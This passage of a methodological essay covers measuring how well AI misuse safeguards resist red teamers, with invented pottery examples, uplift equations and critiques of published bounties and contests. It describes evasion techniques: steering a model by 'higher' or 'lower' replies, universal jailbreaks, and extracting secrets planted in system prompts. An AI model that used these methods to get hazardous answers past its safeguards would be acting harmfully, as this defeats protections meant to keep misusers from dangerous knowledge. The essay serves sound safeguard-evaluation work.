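With λ set to 1, two reused tokens would lower the ratio from 23/22 to 23/24, and the quotation would no longer count. Cooper and colleagues have not validated this penalty. It would also need changes to suit a red team test, because a short prompt can contain the one temperature that matters, and a paraphrase can reveal an answer without reusing its words.

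### Crediting only what the model added

A better method is to grade the prompts with the same rubric as the output, and credit the model only with points that the prompts didn't contain. The organisers would first translate any coded or foreign-language prompts into plain English, as they do with outputs.

The glaze rubric from the grading example has 12 points and a pass mark of four. If an output covers eight points and the prompts already contained five of them, the model added only three, so the submission fails. The table applies the rule to this and three other invented cases.

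| What the red teamer did | Points in the output | Of these, already in the prompts | Points the model added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted in a full answer for the model to repeat | 8 | 8 | 0 | Fail |
| Supplied parts of the answer | 8 | 5 | 3 | Fail |
| Supplied the same parts with one error, which the model corrected | 8 | 4 | 4 | Pass |
| Asked for the cooling rate and other details without supplying any | 8 | 0 | 8 | Pass |

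The grader has to compare the output with the prompts point by point. Suppose the prompts contained five points and the output contains eight, four of which repeat points from the prompts. The model added four points, but subtracting the totals would credit it with only three.

The score should also depend on whether the model or the red teamer produced a point first. Suppose the model reveals the cooling rate on Monday and the red teamer includes it in a prompt on Tuesday. A grader that saw only Tuesday's conversation would deduct the point. The organisers should go through each person's logs from the beginning and credit the model with every point it produced before that person did. If the logs are complete, this also settles the question that the borderline demo case leaves open.

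### Partial knowledge, leading questions and hints

The rule can be too strict when a misuser would plausibly know part of the answer. Suppose the five points in the prompts are in any library book on glazes, but the three the model added are not. The potter could supply the same five points and get the same eight-point answer, yet the submission fails under the rule.

Organisers can avoid this by removing from the rubric, before the test, any points that a novice could easily find. If all the helpful-only answers covered those five points, the baseline falls from eight to three and the pass mark from four to two. The three points that the model added are then enough to pass.

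Leading questions cause a similar problem. If a red teamer asks whether the right temperature is 1,240 degrees and the model confirms it, the model gets no credit because the prompt already contained the temperature. But a potter who was unsure would have learned something from the confirmation.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, offer a way to measure what she learned. They distinguish an attacker who wants to force a particular output from one who wants to learn something. A disclosed target tests for the first kind, while a novice misuser is the second. For the second kind they define leakage from the attacker's belief in the right answer before and after talking to the model:

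Leakage = belief after × log(belief after / belief before)

If the potter thinks four temperatures equally likely and the model's reply makes her 90% sure of the right one, the leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15. If she was already 90% sure and the reply takes her to 95%, the leakage is about 0.05. Multiplying by her final probability keeps the measure low when she remains unsure. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is ninefold, like a rise from 10% to 90%, but counts for a hundredth as much.

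Red teamers who already know the answer have a belief of 1 both before and after seeing the AI system's replies, so the measured leakage is always zero. Organisers would instead need to measure the belief of someone who had seen only the prompts. Glukhov and colleagues use a language model as the attacker and measure its beliefs by the probabilities it assigns to multiple-choice options. Organisers could adapt this by asking a weaker model the target question twice, first with only the red teamer's prompts and then with the replies as well. This would work only if the weaker model didn't already know the answer.

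A comparison with wrong answers is another way to handle leading questions. Cooper and colleagues run the same procedure on texts that the model can't have memorised, and accept a result only if it stands out from those controls. For the potter's question, the organisers could ask about 19 other plausible temperatures in the same words. They would then calculate

p = (1 + number of wrong temperatures the model confirms) / 20

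If the model confirms only the right temperature, p is 1/20, or 5%, which is reasonable evidence that it contributed some knowledge. If it also confirms four wrong ones, p is 25%, and its agreement is much weaker evidence. The wrong temperatures have to be believable, because rejecting an obviously wrong one, such as 200 degrees, shows very little.

The opposite error is harder to catch. A red teamer who knows the answer can steer the model towards it without stating it. If there are 16 possible temperatures and the red teamer responds to each of the model's guesses with "higher" or "lower", four replies are enough to identify the right one. The prompts contain no rubric points, so the rule credits the model with a temperature that came from the red teamer.

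To test for this, the organisers could have someone steer the model towards a wrong temperature in the same way. If the model gives that temperature just as readily, it was only following directions. A more demanding check is to give the red teamer's method to a colleague who doesn't know the answer. If the colleague also gets the right temperature, and can't have inferred it from the method, the method doesn't depend on knowing the answer.

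The graders also need to read prompts more strictly than outputs. When they credit a key phrase in an output despite irrelevant text around it, they err towards overstating the danger. If they read prompts just as generously, a question that lists all 16 temperatures would count as containing the right one, and the model would get no credit for picking it out, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

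### Planted secrets as targets

No published test of misuse safeguards seems to have given red teamers the full answers to its target questions. Organisers of other tests have chosen an answer that no red teamer could already know, such as a random code hidden in the model's instructions, so that nobody could copy the answer or start out knowing more of it than others.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest of this kind. Teams first built defences to protect a random secret, then tried to extract the secrets behind other teams' defences. They could practise freely on copies with different secrets. In the scored phase, each correct secret was worth up to 1,050 points before bonuses and adjustments, minus 50 for every conversation the team had started with that defence. Teams had ten guesses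 per defence and had to identify the conversation that revealed the secret.

The limit on guesses mattered here because the teams didn't know the secrets. Some defenders had added decoy codes, so an attacker who got a plausible code might have had to use up a guess to check it. If the organisers had disclosed the secrets, the decoys would have been useless, and a correct guess would not have shown that an attack had worked. Only the conversation could have shown that, so a test with a disclosed target has to grade transcripts.

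However, a planted code doesn't measure how well safeguards protect dangerous knowledge. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), the target is a random 16-character string. A leak shows that the model followed a user's request over its instructions, but not whether a classifier trained on hazardous subjects would have caught a real answer, or whether that answer would have been accurate enough to use.

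### The danger of handing out answers

Disclosing the target gives red teamers all the answers before they start, whereas those who get nothing out of the model in a blind test see only the questions. If Anthropic had disclosed the answers in its first bounty, it would have given every participant a complete set.

For dangerous subjects, it seems the developer can disclose the target answers only to a few trusted people who already have access to the information. The developer could give a larger red team harmless proxy questions and their answers, if it can justify the proxy. A live grader gives red teamers some of the same help without revealing the answers, but some red teamers will still start out knowing more about the subject than others.

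## When red teamers already know the answers or can look them up

Both blind set-ups assume that red teamers don't know the correct answers. Clymer and colleagues warn that this may be false. A developer that keeps testing after release will eventually ask people questions they have already answered, and a developer that uses harmless proxy questions may pick some whose answers are on the internet. Recruits may also know the answers from studying the subject or working in the field.

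OpenAI's biology bounties could have the first and third of these problems. The permanent programme tests successive models against a "predefined biosafety challenge", and people who applied to the GPT-5.5 contest don't have to apply again. OpenAI doesn't say whether the questions change between models. If they stay the same, someone who got an answer out of GPT-5.5 already has it when testing GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.5 contest also drew on what OpenAI called a vetted list of trusted biology red-teamers, who presumably know more biology than a novice. Anthropic's first bounty had a more mixed group, which Sharma and colleagues say included university professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and newcomers.

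Red teamers can find answers on social media, in research papers and through other AI models, but organisers can't just take away the internet. Misusers can find new jailbreaks in the same places, so Clymer and colleagues want red teamers to have everything a novice would have.

A red teamer who looks up an answer may be behaving realistically. If the potter could find the real firing schedule in a library, she could check the model's answers against it too. The test is flawed when the answer to the proxy question is public but the answer to the real question isn't.

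### How known answers change the hours

In the pottery example with penalties, a blind red teamer needs 26 hours per correct answer, including 24 hours of set-backs. A red teamer who knows the firing schedule still has to get about four candidate answers out of the model, but submits only the right one. The test then measures two hours instead of 26, or even less if the red teamer uses the knowledge to correct the model. If red teamers know the answers to half the questions, the average is 14 hours. The numbers in all the pottery examples are invented.

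Knowing the answers distorts the results less when submissions carry no penalty, because a red teamer who doesn't know them then needs only two hours. The distortion is therefore greatest in the most realistic set-up, where submissions are penalized.

A time limit makes the distortion worse if red teamers can choose the order of the questions. Suppose a red teamer knows five of the ten answers and has 40 hours. She starts with those five, gets them in about 10 hours, and has time for roughly one more. Her record shows six answers at less than seven hours each. Someone who knew none of the answers would average fewer than two in the same time.

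In continuous testing, the error grows from round to round. The table assumes that the organisers draw ten questions at random from a pool of 40 for each round, and that a red teamer remembers the answer to every question she has seen.

| Round | Share of questions she has seen before | Measured hours per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 26 |
| 2 | 25% | 20 |
| 3 | 44% | 15.5 |
| 4 | 58% | 12 |

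By the fourth round, the safeguards look less than half as strong as they did in the first, although nobody has changed them. Clymer and colleagues want a developer to respond to rising risk by hardening its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. This false alarm could therefore lead a developer to take either step unnecessarily.

Prior knowledge can also hide the difference between two safeguards. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer biology questions with and without AI models. They suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misusers better than refusals do, because people recognise a refusal and look for another way. Suppose one safeguard doubles the potter's time per candidate to an hour, and another halves the share of right candidates to one in eight. A blind red teamer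 needs 28 hours per answer against the first and 60 against the second. A red teamer who knows the answers needs four hours against either, so a developer relying on that result would see no reason to prefer the second safeguard.

### Why a public proxy can err in either direction

Safeguards look weaker than they are when red teamers already know the answers, or when the safeguards block a proxy question less firmly than the real one. The dangerous error is to overestimate the safeguards, which happens when they have been trained more on the proxy than on the real question.

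A developer can keep its own test questions from the safeguard team. If it uses a public proxy instead, it is hard to keep those questions out of the training data that the team and its automated tools collect from the internet.

Both errors can occur in the same test. In the table, the real question still takes 26 hours, and a quarter of the candidates are right in every case.

| Safeguards on the proxy | Time per candidate | Measured hours if the answer is unknown | Measured hours if the answer is known |
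|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than on the real question | 15 minutes | 25 | 1 |
| Equally strong | 30 minutes | 26 | 2 |
| Stronger | 6.5 hours | 50 | 26 |
| Much stronger | 10 hours | 64 | 40 |

In the third row, the two errors cancel, so a red team that knows the answer gets the right number by accident. In the fourth, the test overstates the barrier even though the red team knows the answer. Public answers therefore don't guarantee that a developer's result is conservative.

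Recent tests of classifiers suggest that familiarity with public questions can greatly increase accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten publicly available classifiers on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. The classifier with the best overall accuracy, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. For one of IBM's classifiers, the gap was 6.5 points. However, many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research work, so they may have been harder as well as unfamiliar.

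*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even sharper fall for another classifier, protectai-v2. Its F1 score was perfect on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 examples it had not seen. F1 combines the share of attacks a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The two tests may have contained different kinds of attack, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference. Both studies used fixed prompts, and neither measured how long a person would need to get past the classifier.

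*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), a paper on contaminated benchmarks, points out that deleting the exact test questions from the training data can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the questions that still point a model to the answer. For a classifier, the equivalent would be a hundred requests in its training data that closely resemble the proxy.

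A small change to the proxy can reveal the problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on versions of 89 familiar programming tasks with changed requirements or starting code, one AI model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and another's from 83.8% to 68.0%. A safeguard tester could similarly repeat the red team's attempts on a blue glaze instead of a red one. If the attempts succeed much more often on the blue glaze, and the two requests are about equally dangerous, the safeguards are probably tuned too closely to the red one.

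### What domain training changes

Training in a field raises the share of questions a person can answer without the protected model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on a virology test and 10.4% on a test about human pathogens. Experts with only the internet scored 22.2% and 31.0%, although they had at most half an hour per question. The experts still got most of the questions wrong, so organisers shouldn't assume that someone with a biology degree knows all the answers.

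As a rough illustration, we can apply the scores on the second test to the pottery example. If red teamers know 31% of the answers, the average is about 18.5 hours per answer, and if they know 10.4%, it is about 23.5. That difference of about five hours matters, but it is much smaller than the difference between 26 hours and two. Reusing questions can distort the average more, because a returning red teamer may know every answer.

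Domain training also helps people with questions they don't know the answer to, because it makes bad answers easier to spot. Novices seem to be poor at this. When participants in the study were completely confident in an answer, those with access to models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without access were right about 35% of the time. So a novice misuser who is sure of an answer may still be more likely than not to suffer a setback.

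About 83% of the novices with models tried to verify the output, so that result wasn't because they accepted everything they read. Yet they scored 25.3% on a molecular biology test, while models working alone scored 49.2%. Some may have asked poor questions or rejected right answers. The experts worked without models, so the study doesn't show how much better they would have been at judging the same output. To measure that, researchers would have to give experts and novices identical answers and record which ones each group would act on.

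Even a correct written answer may be worth less to a novice than to someone with training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory in which access to models did not help novices complete the main sequence of tasks, though few completed it with or without access. The researchers suggest that benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are to untrained people, but also that participants with better prompting skills might have achieved more. A trained red teamer who judges an answer complete may be filling in steps that a novice would miss.

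### Finding out what red teamers knew

The most direct check is to have each recruit answer the target questions before the test, without a model or the internet. This catches people who can state the firing temperature, but not those who would recognise it when the model produced it. A multiple-choice version measures recognition. If each of n questions has four options and people guess when they don't know, the number known is about

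(number right − n/4) / (3/4)

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, someone who gets seven out of ten right probably knew about six and guessed the other. But the options would narrow each answer down to four possibilities, so the organisers would have to test recruits on similar questions instead of the real ones, which makes the estimate less direct. Recruits may also hide what they know if they think that knowing the answers could lose them a place on the team or part of their bonus.

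A control group that has the internet but no model shows which answers people can look up. Vaccaro and colleagues make such a group a basic requirement of uplift studies and complain that red team reports rarely include one. The group has to avoid AI summaries in search results, which Zhang and colleagues told their control participants to turn off. It also has to be large enough, because if none of ten people finds an answer, as many as 26% of similar people might still be able to find it, at 95% confidence. A control group paid by the hour may not search as hard as red teamers who earn a bonus for each answer.

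In a study by Zhang and colleagues, both groups received the published paper describing the method for one long virology task. The control group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers think that supplying the paper removed most of the models' advantage. They also report that some models refused to help and that participants' instructions lacked a required section, so the paper may not be the only cause.

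The organisers can also search for their own questions online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that browse the web while taking a test, distinguishes three levels of leak: search results that point to the benchmark, pages with the question's wording or context, and pages with the answer. The organisers can still use a question if they find only the first two levels, but the answer may soon appear online too.

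Transcripts of the red teamers' conversations with the model show whether anyone submitted an answer from memory, which doesn't test the safeguards. They don't prove that a red teamer didn't know the answer, because someone who knows it can still get it from the model and pick it out. But they do include the candidate answers that the red teamer discarded. If the model gave three wrong schedules for the potter's question before the right one, the organisers could add eight hours for each wrong schedule and arrive at 26 hours again. This is only an estimate, because a novice might also have discarded some of the wrong schedules, and a knowledgeable red teamer may have steered the model away from others.

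Unusually few wrong submissions can be a sign that a red teamer already knew the answers or looked them up. If a quarter of candidate answers are right and a red teamer submits them all, ten correct answers should come with about 30 wrong ones. The sign is weaker when a penalty for wrong submissions makes people check their answers. Someone whose checks make each submission 90% likely to be right has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row. Fully confident novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were right 45% of the time, and at that rate the chance of getting even five in a row is about 2%. A run like that from a supposed novice is a reason to look at the logs, though easy questions could also explain it.

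In continuous testing, the organisers can compare first attempts with repeats. Comparing only old questions is misleading, because returning red teamers have also become better at evading safeguards, a skill the test should count. The organisers should therefore give old and new questions to both newcomers and returners, against the same version of the safeguards. For example, if newcomers take 26 hours on either set, the two sets are probably equally hard. If returners then take 20 hours on new questions and 10 on old ones, the fall from 26 to 20 hours is due to skill, and the fall from 20 to 10 is due to familiarity with the questions.

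### Remedies and their costs

Writing new questions for every round avoids reuse, but each one needs a rubric and helpful-only answers, and someone has to show that it is as hard as the question it replaces. A pool of 40 questions used in order, ten at a time, lasts four rounds without repeats, while random draws from the same pool produce repeats in the second round. Rewording the old questions takes less work but helps little, because a person who knows the firing schedule will recognise it however the question is worded.

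Keeping the questions unpublished makes it harder for red teamers to prepare for them and for safeguard teams to train on them. But an unpublished question can still have a public answer, and returning red teamers can still remember what they learned. Outsiders also can't check unpublished questions.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one of them, Humanity's Last Exam. They continued with the other, LAB-Bench, because few of its questions were online, and asked participants not to look at the answers. They trusted participants to comply partly because most of those doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Organisers of a red team test can't rely on the same reasoning, because red teamers need a bonus to keep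 them trying.

The obvious remedy is to recruit red teamers who lack domain knowledge. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, which doesn't require knowledge of biology or ceramics. Such people are closer to the novice misuser in the way that matters for set-backs. But the scheme also removes contractors who perform much worse than the others, and if some of the team know the answers, those who don't will look like poor performers. After a few rounds, the developer could have unintentionally selected the most knowledgeable red teamers. To avoid this, it should judge contractors on questions that are new to all of them.

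Untrained recruits who succeed on a real question learn something dangerous that an expert might already have known, which may be one reason OpenAI invites trusted specialists. Untrained recruits may also miss weaknesses that only a specialist would think to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's composition and instructions can significantly influence what it finds. A developer could use both groups but report their hours separately, using the untrained recruits to estimate a novice's effort and the specialists to find flaws.

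When red teamers already know some of the answers, the organisers can report scores on those questions separately from the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* offers a precedent, though copying its method directly would be a mistake. The researchers found that some models could write out whole test questions and answers they had not been shown during the test, and recalculated each model's score with every such question marked wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55 points, and from first to last among four models.

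Marking leaked questions wrong is cautious when the score measures a model's ability. In a safeguard test it is incautious, because each failure by the red team makes the safeguards look stronger. For example, if a red teamer correctly answers all five questions she already knew and one of the five she didn't, marking the known ones wrong gives her one out of ten, even though she got one out of five on the questions she didn't know.

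| How the organisers treat known questions | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Count them like the others | 6 of 10 answered |
| Count them as failures | 1 of 10 answered |
| Leave them out | 1 of 5 answered |
| Report them separately | 5 of 5 known and 1 of 5 unknown answered |

The second row makes the safeguards look twice as strong as the third, for no good reason. The fourth keeps all the information, including that the model gave five correct answers to someone who could recognise them. But splitting the questions relies on the checks to sort them correctly, and it leaves fewer questions in each group. People also tend to know the easier answers, so the unknown questions may be harder than the set as a whole.

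The last remedy is to switch to a disclosed target. This gives everyone the same knowledge, but the test no longer measures set-backs. To keep measuring some of them, the organisers could disclose only the answers that some of the team already know and keep the rest of the test blind. They shouldn't average the hours from the two parts, because those hours would measure different things.

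## Turning scored submissions into hours of effort and an estimate of risk

After grading, the organisers have a list of submissions with scores and times. The developer needs to know how much harm people would do with the protected model that they couldn't have done without it. Clymer and colleagues estimate this from the scores and times in two stages. For each red teamer, they first draw an evasion cost curve, which relates the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of target questions answered. They then put the curves into an uplift model, a set of equations that converts extra hours into a level of risk.

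### Recording the hours

Participants in a public bounty may not keep timesheets, so Sharma and colleagues estimated hours from the usage logs of Anthropic's first bounty. They divided time into equal intervals and counted a participant as active in each interval when that person sent at least one query. They then multiplied the number of active intervals by the interval length to get the hours.

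The number of hours counted depends on the length of the interval. Suppose the potter sends messages at 9:05, 9:20 and 11:50. Half-hour intervals give one hour of work, one-hour intervals give two, and a three-hour interval from nine to noon gives three. Short intervals miss the time she spends reading and planning, while long ones include her breaks.

Sharma and colleagues chose the length that best matched the hours reported by 69 participants in a survey, which gave the mean estimate of 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They paid $50 per reply and told participants that the payment didn't depend on the hours they reported. They warn that people may have overstated their hours, which would make the total too high and the safeguards look stronger than they are. The paper seems right to use a figure near the bottom of the interval, over 3,000 hours, as its headline claim.

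The interval is wide because an ordinary 90% interval proved much too narrow when tested on the survey replies. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly fitted the length on 45 of the replies and predicted the total for the other 24. To cover the true total in 90% of these trials, they had to use almost the whole range of their resampled estimates, from roughly the 0.05th percentile to the 99.95th. Attack software mattered less, since leaving out queries sent faster than a person could type them moved the mean by under 150 hours.

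Using the same interval length for everyone can give a reasonable total but badly wrong hours for individuals. Someone who spends six hours writing an attack program and ten minutes running it gets credit for only one or two intervals. Organisers who want a curve for each person should ask red teamers to log when they start and stop, and should check those times against the usage logs.

### People who never succeed

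Suppose a red teamer gets her first answer after 3 hours, the second after 5, the third after 12 and the fourth after 30, and gives up after 40 hours. (All numbers in the pottery and red team examples below are invented.) If E(r) is the time she needs to get r answers, then E(4) is 30 hours, and E(5) is unknown but more than 40 hours. Statisticians call such a time censored. In Anthropic's first bounty, every participant's time for the full set of ten answers was censored.

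Organisers can easily mishandle these times. Suppose five people try one question. Three pass after 10, 20 and 30 hours, and two stop without an answer after 15 and 40 hours.

| Method | Estimated time for one answer |
|---|---|
| Average the three successes | 20 hours |
| Treat the two who stopped as if they had passed at that point | 23 hours |
| Take the median of a survival curve | 30 hours |
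| Divide everyone's hours by the number of successes | 38 hours |

The first two methods are wrong because they ignore how much longer the unsuccessful people would have needed. The last method, the estimate used earlier for tests with penalties, works if the chance of success per hour is constant.

A survival curve doesn't need that assumption. At hour 10, one of five people passes, so the share who haven't passed falls to 80%. One person leaves at hour 15, and one of the remaining three passes at hour 20, so the share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. At hour 30, one of the last two passes, and the share falls to 27%. This is the first time it drops below half, so the median is 30 hours.

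This method treats people who stop as if they had the same prospects as those who continue. The estimate therefore makes the safeguards look too weak when people stop because they are stuck, since they would probably have needed longer, and too strong when the best red teamers leave for a better-paid contest. The organisers should ask people why they stopped.

If nobody finds a universal jailbreak, the data give only a lower bound on the average time needed to find one. If such jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate per hour of red teaming, a 4,720-hour test without one implies, at 95% confidence, that the average is at least 4,720 / 3, or about 1,600 hours. At the low end of Anthropic's interval, the bound is about 1,100 hours. But this calculation treats 183 people working 26 hours each like one person working for more than two years. An attack that takes 200 hours of continuous work to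 develop might never appear in such a test.

Clymer and colleagues combine the individual curves into one smooth function and extrapolate it beyond the longest time anyone worked. They consider this difficult, which is one reason they want the red team to keep working while the model is in use, for months if necessary. A developer that tests only occasionally should extrapolate more cautiously.

### Question order

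Clymer and colleagues let red teamers take the questions in any order, but a misuser needs the answers in the order her project requires. Suppose five of ten questions take an hour each, the other five take ten hours each, and a red teamer has 20 hours.

| Order of questions | Answers after 20 hours |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the red teamer | 6 |
| Random | 2.9 on average |
| Order of the project, if the easy stage comes first | 6 |
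| Order of the project, if the hard stage comes first | 2 |

A random order would overstate the barrier for a project that starts with the easy questions. Following the project's order is more realistic, although it requires more work from threat-model experts. Red teamers then have to start at different points, or nobody would test the later questions. Clymer and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which red teamers choose questions freely but their score is the lowest number of answers in any category. In the example that score is one, since two hard answers would leave no time for an easy one.

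All ten questions take 55 hours in any order, so the order matters only when people don't finish, and it matters a great deal if the organisers then extrapolate from the partial results. A red teamer who starts with the easy questions has five answers after five hours, and extending a straight line through that point gives an estimate of ten hours for all ten questions, rather than 55.

### Pay and motives

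Clymer and colleagues propose two groups of red teamers. Contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus that rises with the risk their results imply, so both speed and success earn them more. Participants in a public bounty earn money only for the questions they answer.

Prizes and wages probably produce different curves. Someone who sees a 5% chance of winning $15,000 in the next 100 hours expects to earn $7.50 an hour, and may well stop. A contractor on a wage can afford to continue. Anthropic's first bounty paid about $92,000, excluding survey payments, or roughly $19 per estimated hour. The figure is $28 at the low end of the interval for total hours and $12 at the high end.

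The curves also depend on the standard for payment. Anthropic's bounty paid out once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so its curves would be of little use for estimating how long a more detailed answer takes.

### Bans as added time

Clymer and colleagues add hours to a red teamer's record in place of each ban. They get the number of hours from a separate ban evaluation, in which a second red team tries to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks and experts add an estimate for illegal methods that the red team can't use. The developer needs to do this evaluation only once for a given set of checks.

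Suppose a new account takes 12 hours to get and the potter loses one after every five answers. Over 30 answers she would lose six accounts, which adds 72 hours, or nine working days. A novice might set off more bans than a skilled red teamer, so this probably understates the delay.

Some of the delay may be waiting. If an identity check takes three days but only an hour of work, the organisers have to decide whether to count the three days or the hour, and use the same measure when they estimate how long misusers are willing to continue. A ban can also frighten someone into giving up or lead to a police report, and hours don't capture either effect.

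Developers already test components separately to some extent. When the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI switched off certain mitigations and enforcement measures so that the Institute could examine individual parts of the system.

### The uplift model

With the curves and the ban times in hand, a developer can estimate risk. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues uses these quantities:

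| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of misuse attempts, here per year |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt |
| T | Time that a misuser is willing to put into an attempt, which varies between people |
| f_T(t) | Probability density of T, which describes how common each value t is |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unprotected assistant |
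| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the protected assistant |
| r | Number of dangerous requests answered so far |
| Q | Requests per unit of time that a novice makes with the unprotected assistant |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests |
| R_none, R_post | Expected damage without the assistant and with the protected assistant |
| U | Uplift, the damage that the protected assistant adds |

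Threat-model experts estimate a, D, f_T and p_none. They estimate p_pre and Q with the help of tests of what the unprotected model can do. Only E(r) comes from the red team. The equations are

U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The integrals run from zero to infinity and average the chance of success over people with different amounts of patience. The last equation connects the red team test to the risk. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days and give some chance of success. With safeguards, the misuser reaches the same chance after a further delay of E(r).

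The paper's equation for R_none uses p_pre, but by the paper's definitions it should use p_none. This looks like a slip, since R_none is the risk with no assistant. Safeguards only slow people down, so p_post is never above p_pre, and the printed equation would give every assistant with safeguards an uplift of zero or less.

### One project under three set-ups

Suppose the potter's project needs 30 requests and she makes three a day, so r is 30, Q is 3 and the project takes ten days without safeguards. In the earlier examples, evasion takes 26 hours per request in the blind test with penalties, two hours in the blind test with free submissions and one hour with a disclosed target. If she works eight hours a day, the delay is 30 × 26 / 8, or 97.5 days, with penalties, 7.5 days with free submissions and 3.75 days with a disclosed target.

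To turn days of effort into an estimate of risk, suppose that 100 potters a year attempt the project and that each would give up after some number of days. Assume also that half of those who get all 30 answers succeed and that nobody succeeds with fewer. Without an AI assistant, they could find the same answers in libraries in 60 days.

| Case | Days needed | Potters willing to work that long | Successes per year | Uplift |
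|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 20 | 10 | |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Disclosed target | 13.75 | 70 | 35 | 25 |
| Blind, free submissions | 17.5 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Blind, with penalties | 107.5 | 4 | 2 | −8 |

If each success costs a rival pottery £1,000 in sales, the uplift is £25,000 a year in the test with a disclosed target and £20,000 in the test with free submissions. A developer with a limit of £5,000 could release the model based on the test with penalties, but not based on either of the others, although the safeguards are the same in all three.

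The negative uplift in the last row is an error of the model. It would mean that releasing the assistant prevents eight successes, because potters spend 107.5 days using it when they could finish in 60 days in a library. Clymer and colleagues assume that misusers make the same requests as they would without safeguards, only more slowly. A simple correction is to use the larger of p_post and p_none at each time t. The last row then has ten successes and an uplift of zero.

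A second problem is double counting. Of the 26 hours, 24 are set-backs from wrong answers, but an unprotected model gives wrong answers too. If it is right half the time, each right answer comes with one eight-hour set-back on average even without safeguards, and the project takes 40 days instead of ten. The safeguards then add 67.5 days, for a total of 107.5. A developer that added 97.5 days to the 40-day baseline would count 30 days of set-backs twice. To avoid this, organisers need to measure how often the helpful-only model is wrong on the same questions.

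Averaging the red teamers' curves can also hide risk. Suppose half of them need two hours per request and half need 50. The average is 26 hours, which gives an uplift of zero after the correction. But if misusers vary in the same way, half of the potters can finish in 17.5 days. Of those 50, 30 are willing to work that long and 15 succeed. The other 50 go to the library, where five succeed. That makes 20 successes and an uplift of ten. Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a random variable to account for this variation, which a developer leaves out by putting a single average into the equation.

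Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy and say that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose each one so that it overstates the risk. For example, they assume that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, a cut-off that the pottery example does not include. They also assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only through time.

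Sharma and colleagues make a simpler calculation that leaves out time. They treat a complex project as a series of steps. Based on their most successful red teamer, they give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. If every step required a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. They conclude that the safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for long projects, but stress that the calculation is only an illustration. The result is sensitive to persistence, since three independent rounds of the same effort would raise the chance per step to 93.6% and the chance of completing all ten steps to 52%.

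### Strategies that work more than once

The worked case multiplies the hours per request by 30, which makes sense only if every answer takes fresh effort. A universal jailbreak has to be found only once. Suppose the potter spends 20 hours finding one that gives answers as good as the unprotected model's, and that using it takes no extra time. Her project then takes 12.5 days instead of 107.5. A project with 300 requests would take 102.5 days instead of 1,075.

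The equation can represent this, because E(r) may rise steeply and then stay flat. The error comes from extrapolating a curve that ends before the red teamer finds a universal jailbreak. A red teamer who gets one answer every ten hours seems to need 300 hours for 30 answers. If she finds a universal jailbreak in hour 31, she could have all 30 by hour 34.

How much time a reusable strategy saves also depends on its accuracy. If the potter's jailbreak gets past the safeguards but only a quarter of the answers are right, she still loses 24 hours to set-backs on each request and needs 102.5 days. However, the AI Security Institute reports that its universal jailbreaks extract information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

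The developer can limit the damage by patching, which means retraining the safeguards on jailbreaks it discovers. Suppose each new jailbreak takes the potter another 20 hours and she can use only three answers a day.

| Working days before the developer patches a jailbreak | Answers per jailbreak | Jailbreaks needed | Total days for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 35 |
| 5 | 15 | 2 | 15 |
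| Never patched | 30 | 1 | 12.5 |

Fast patching nearly triples the length of the project in this example. The benefit shrinks if a small change to the old jailbreak gets past the patch. Clymer and colleagues propose a separate test for developers whose red teams rarely find jailbreaks. When someone finds one, the developer edits it into several variations and gives each to a different red teamer. Each variation is another trial of how well the patching works, so the result depends less on a single lucky find.

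Patching may also fail for a while. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that gives itself one month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access once it estimates that risk is on course to reach the limit. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that appears after release and removes all protection. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit.

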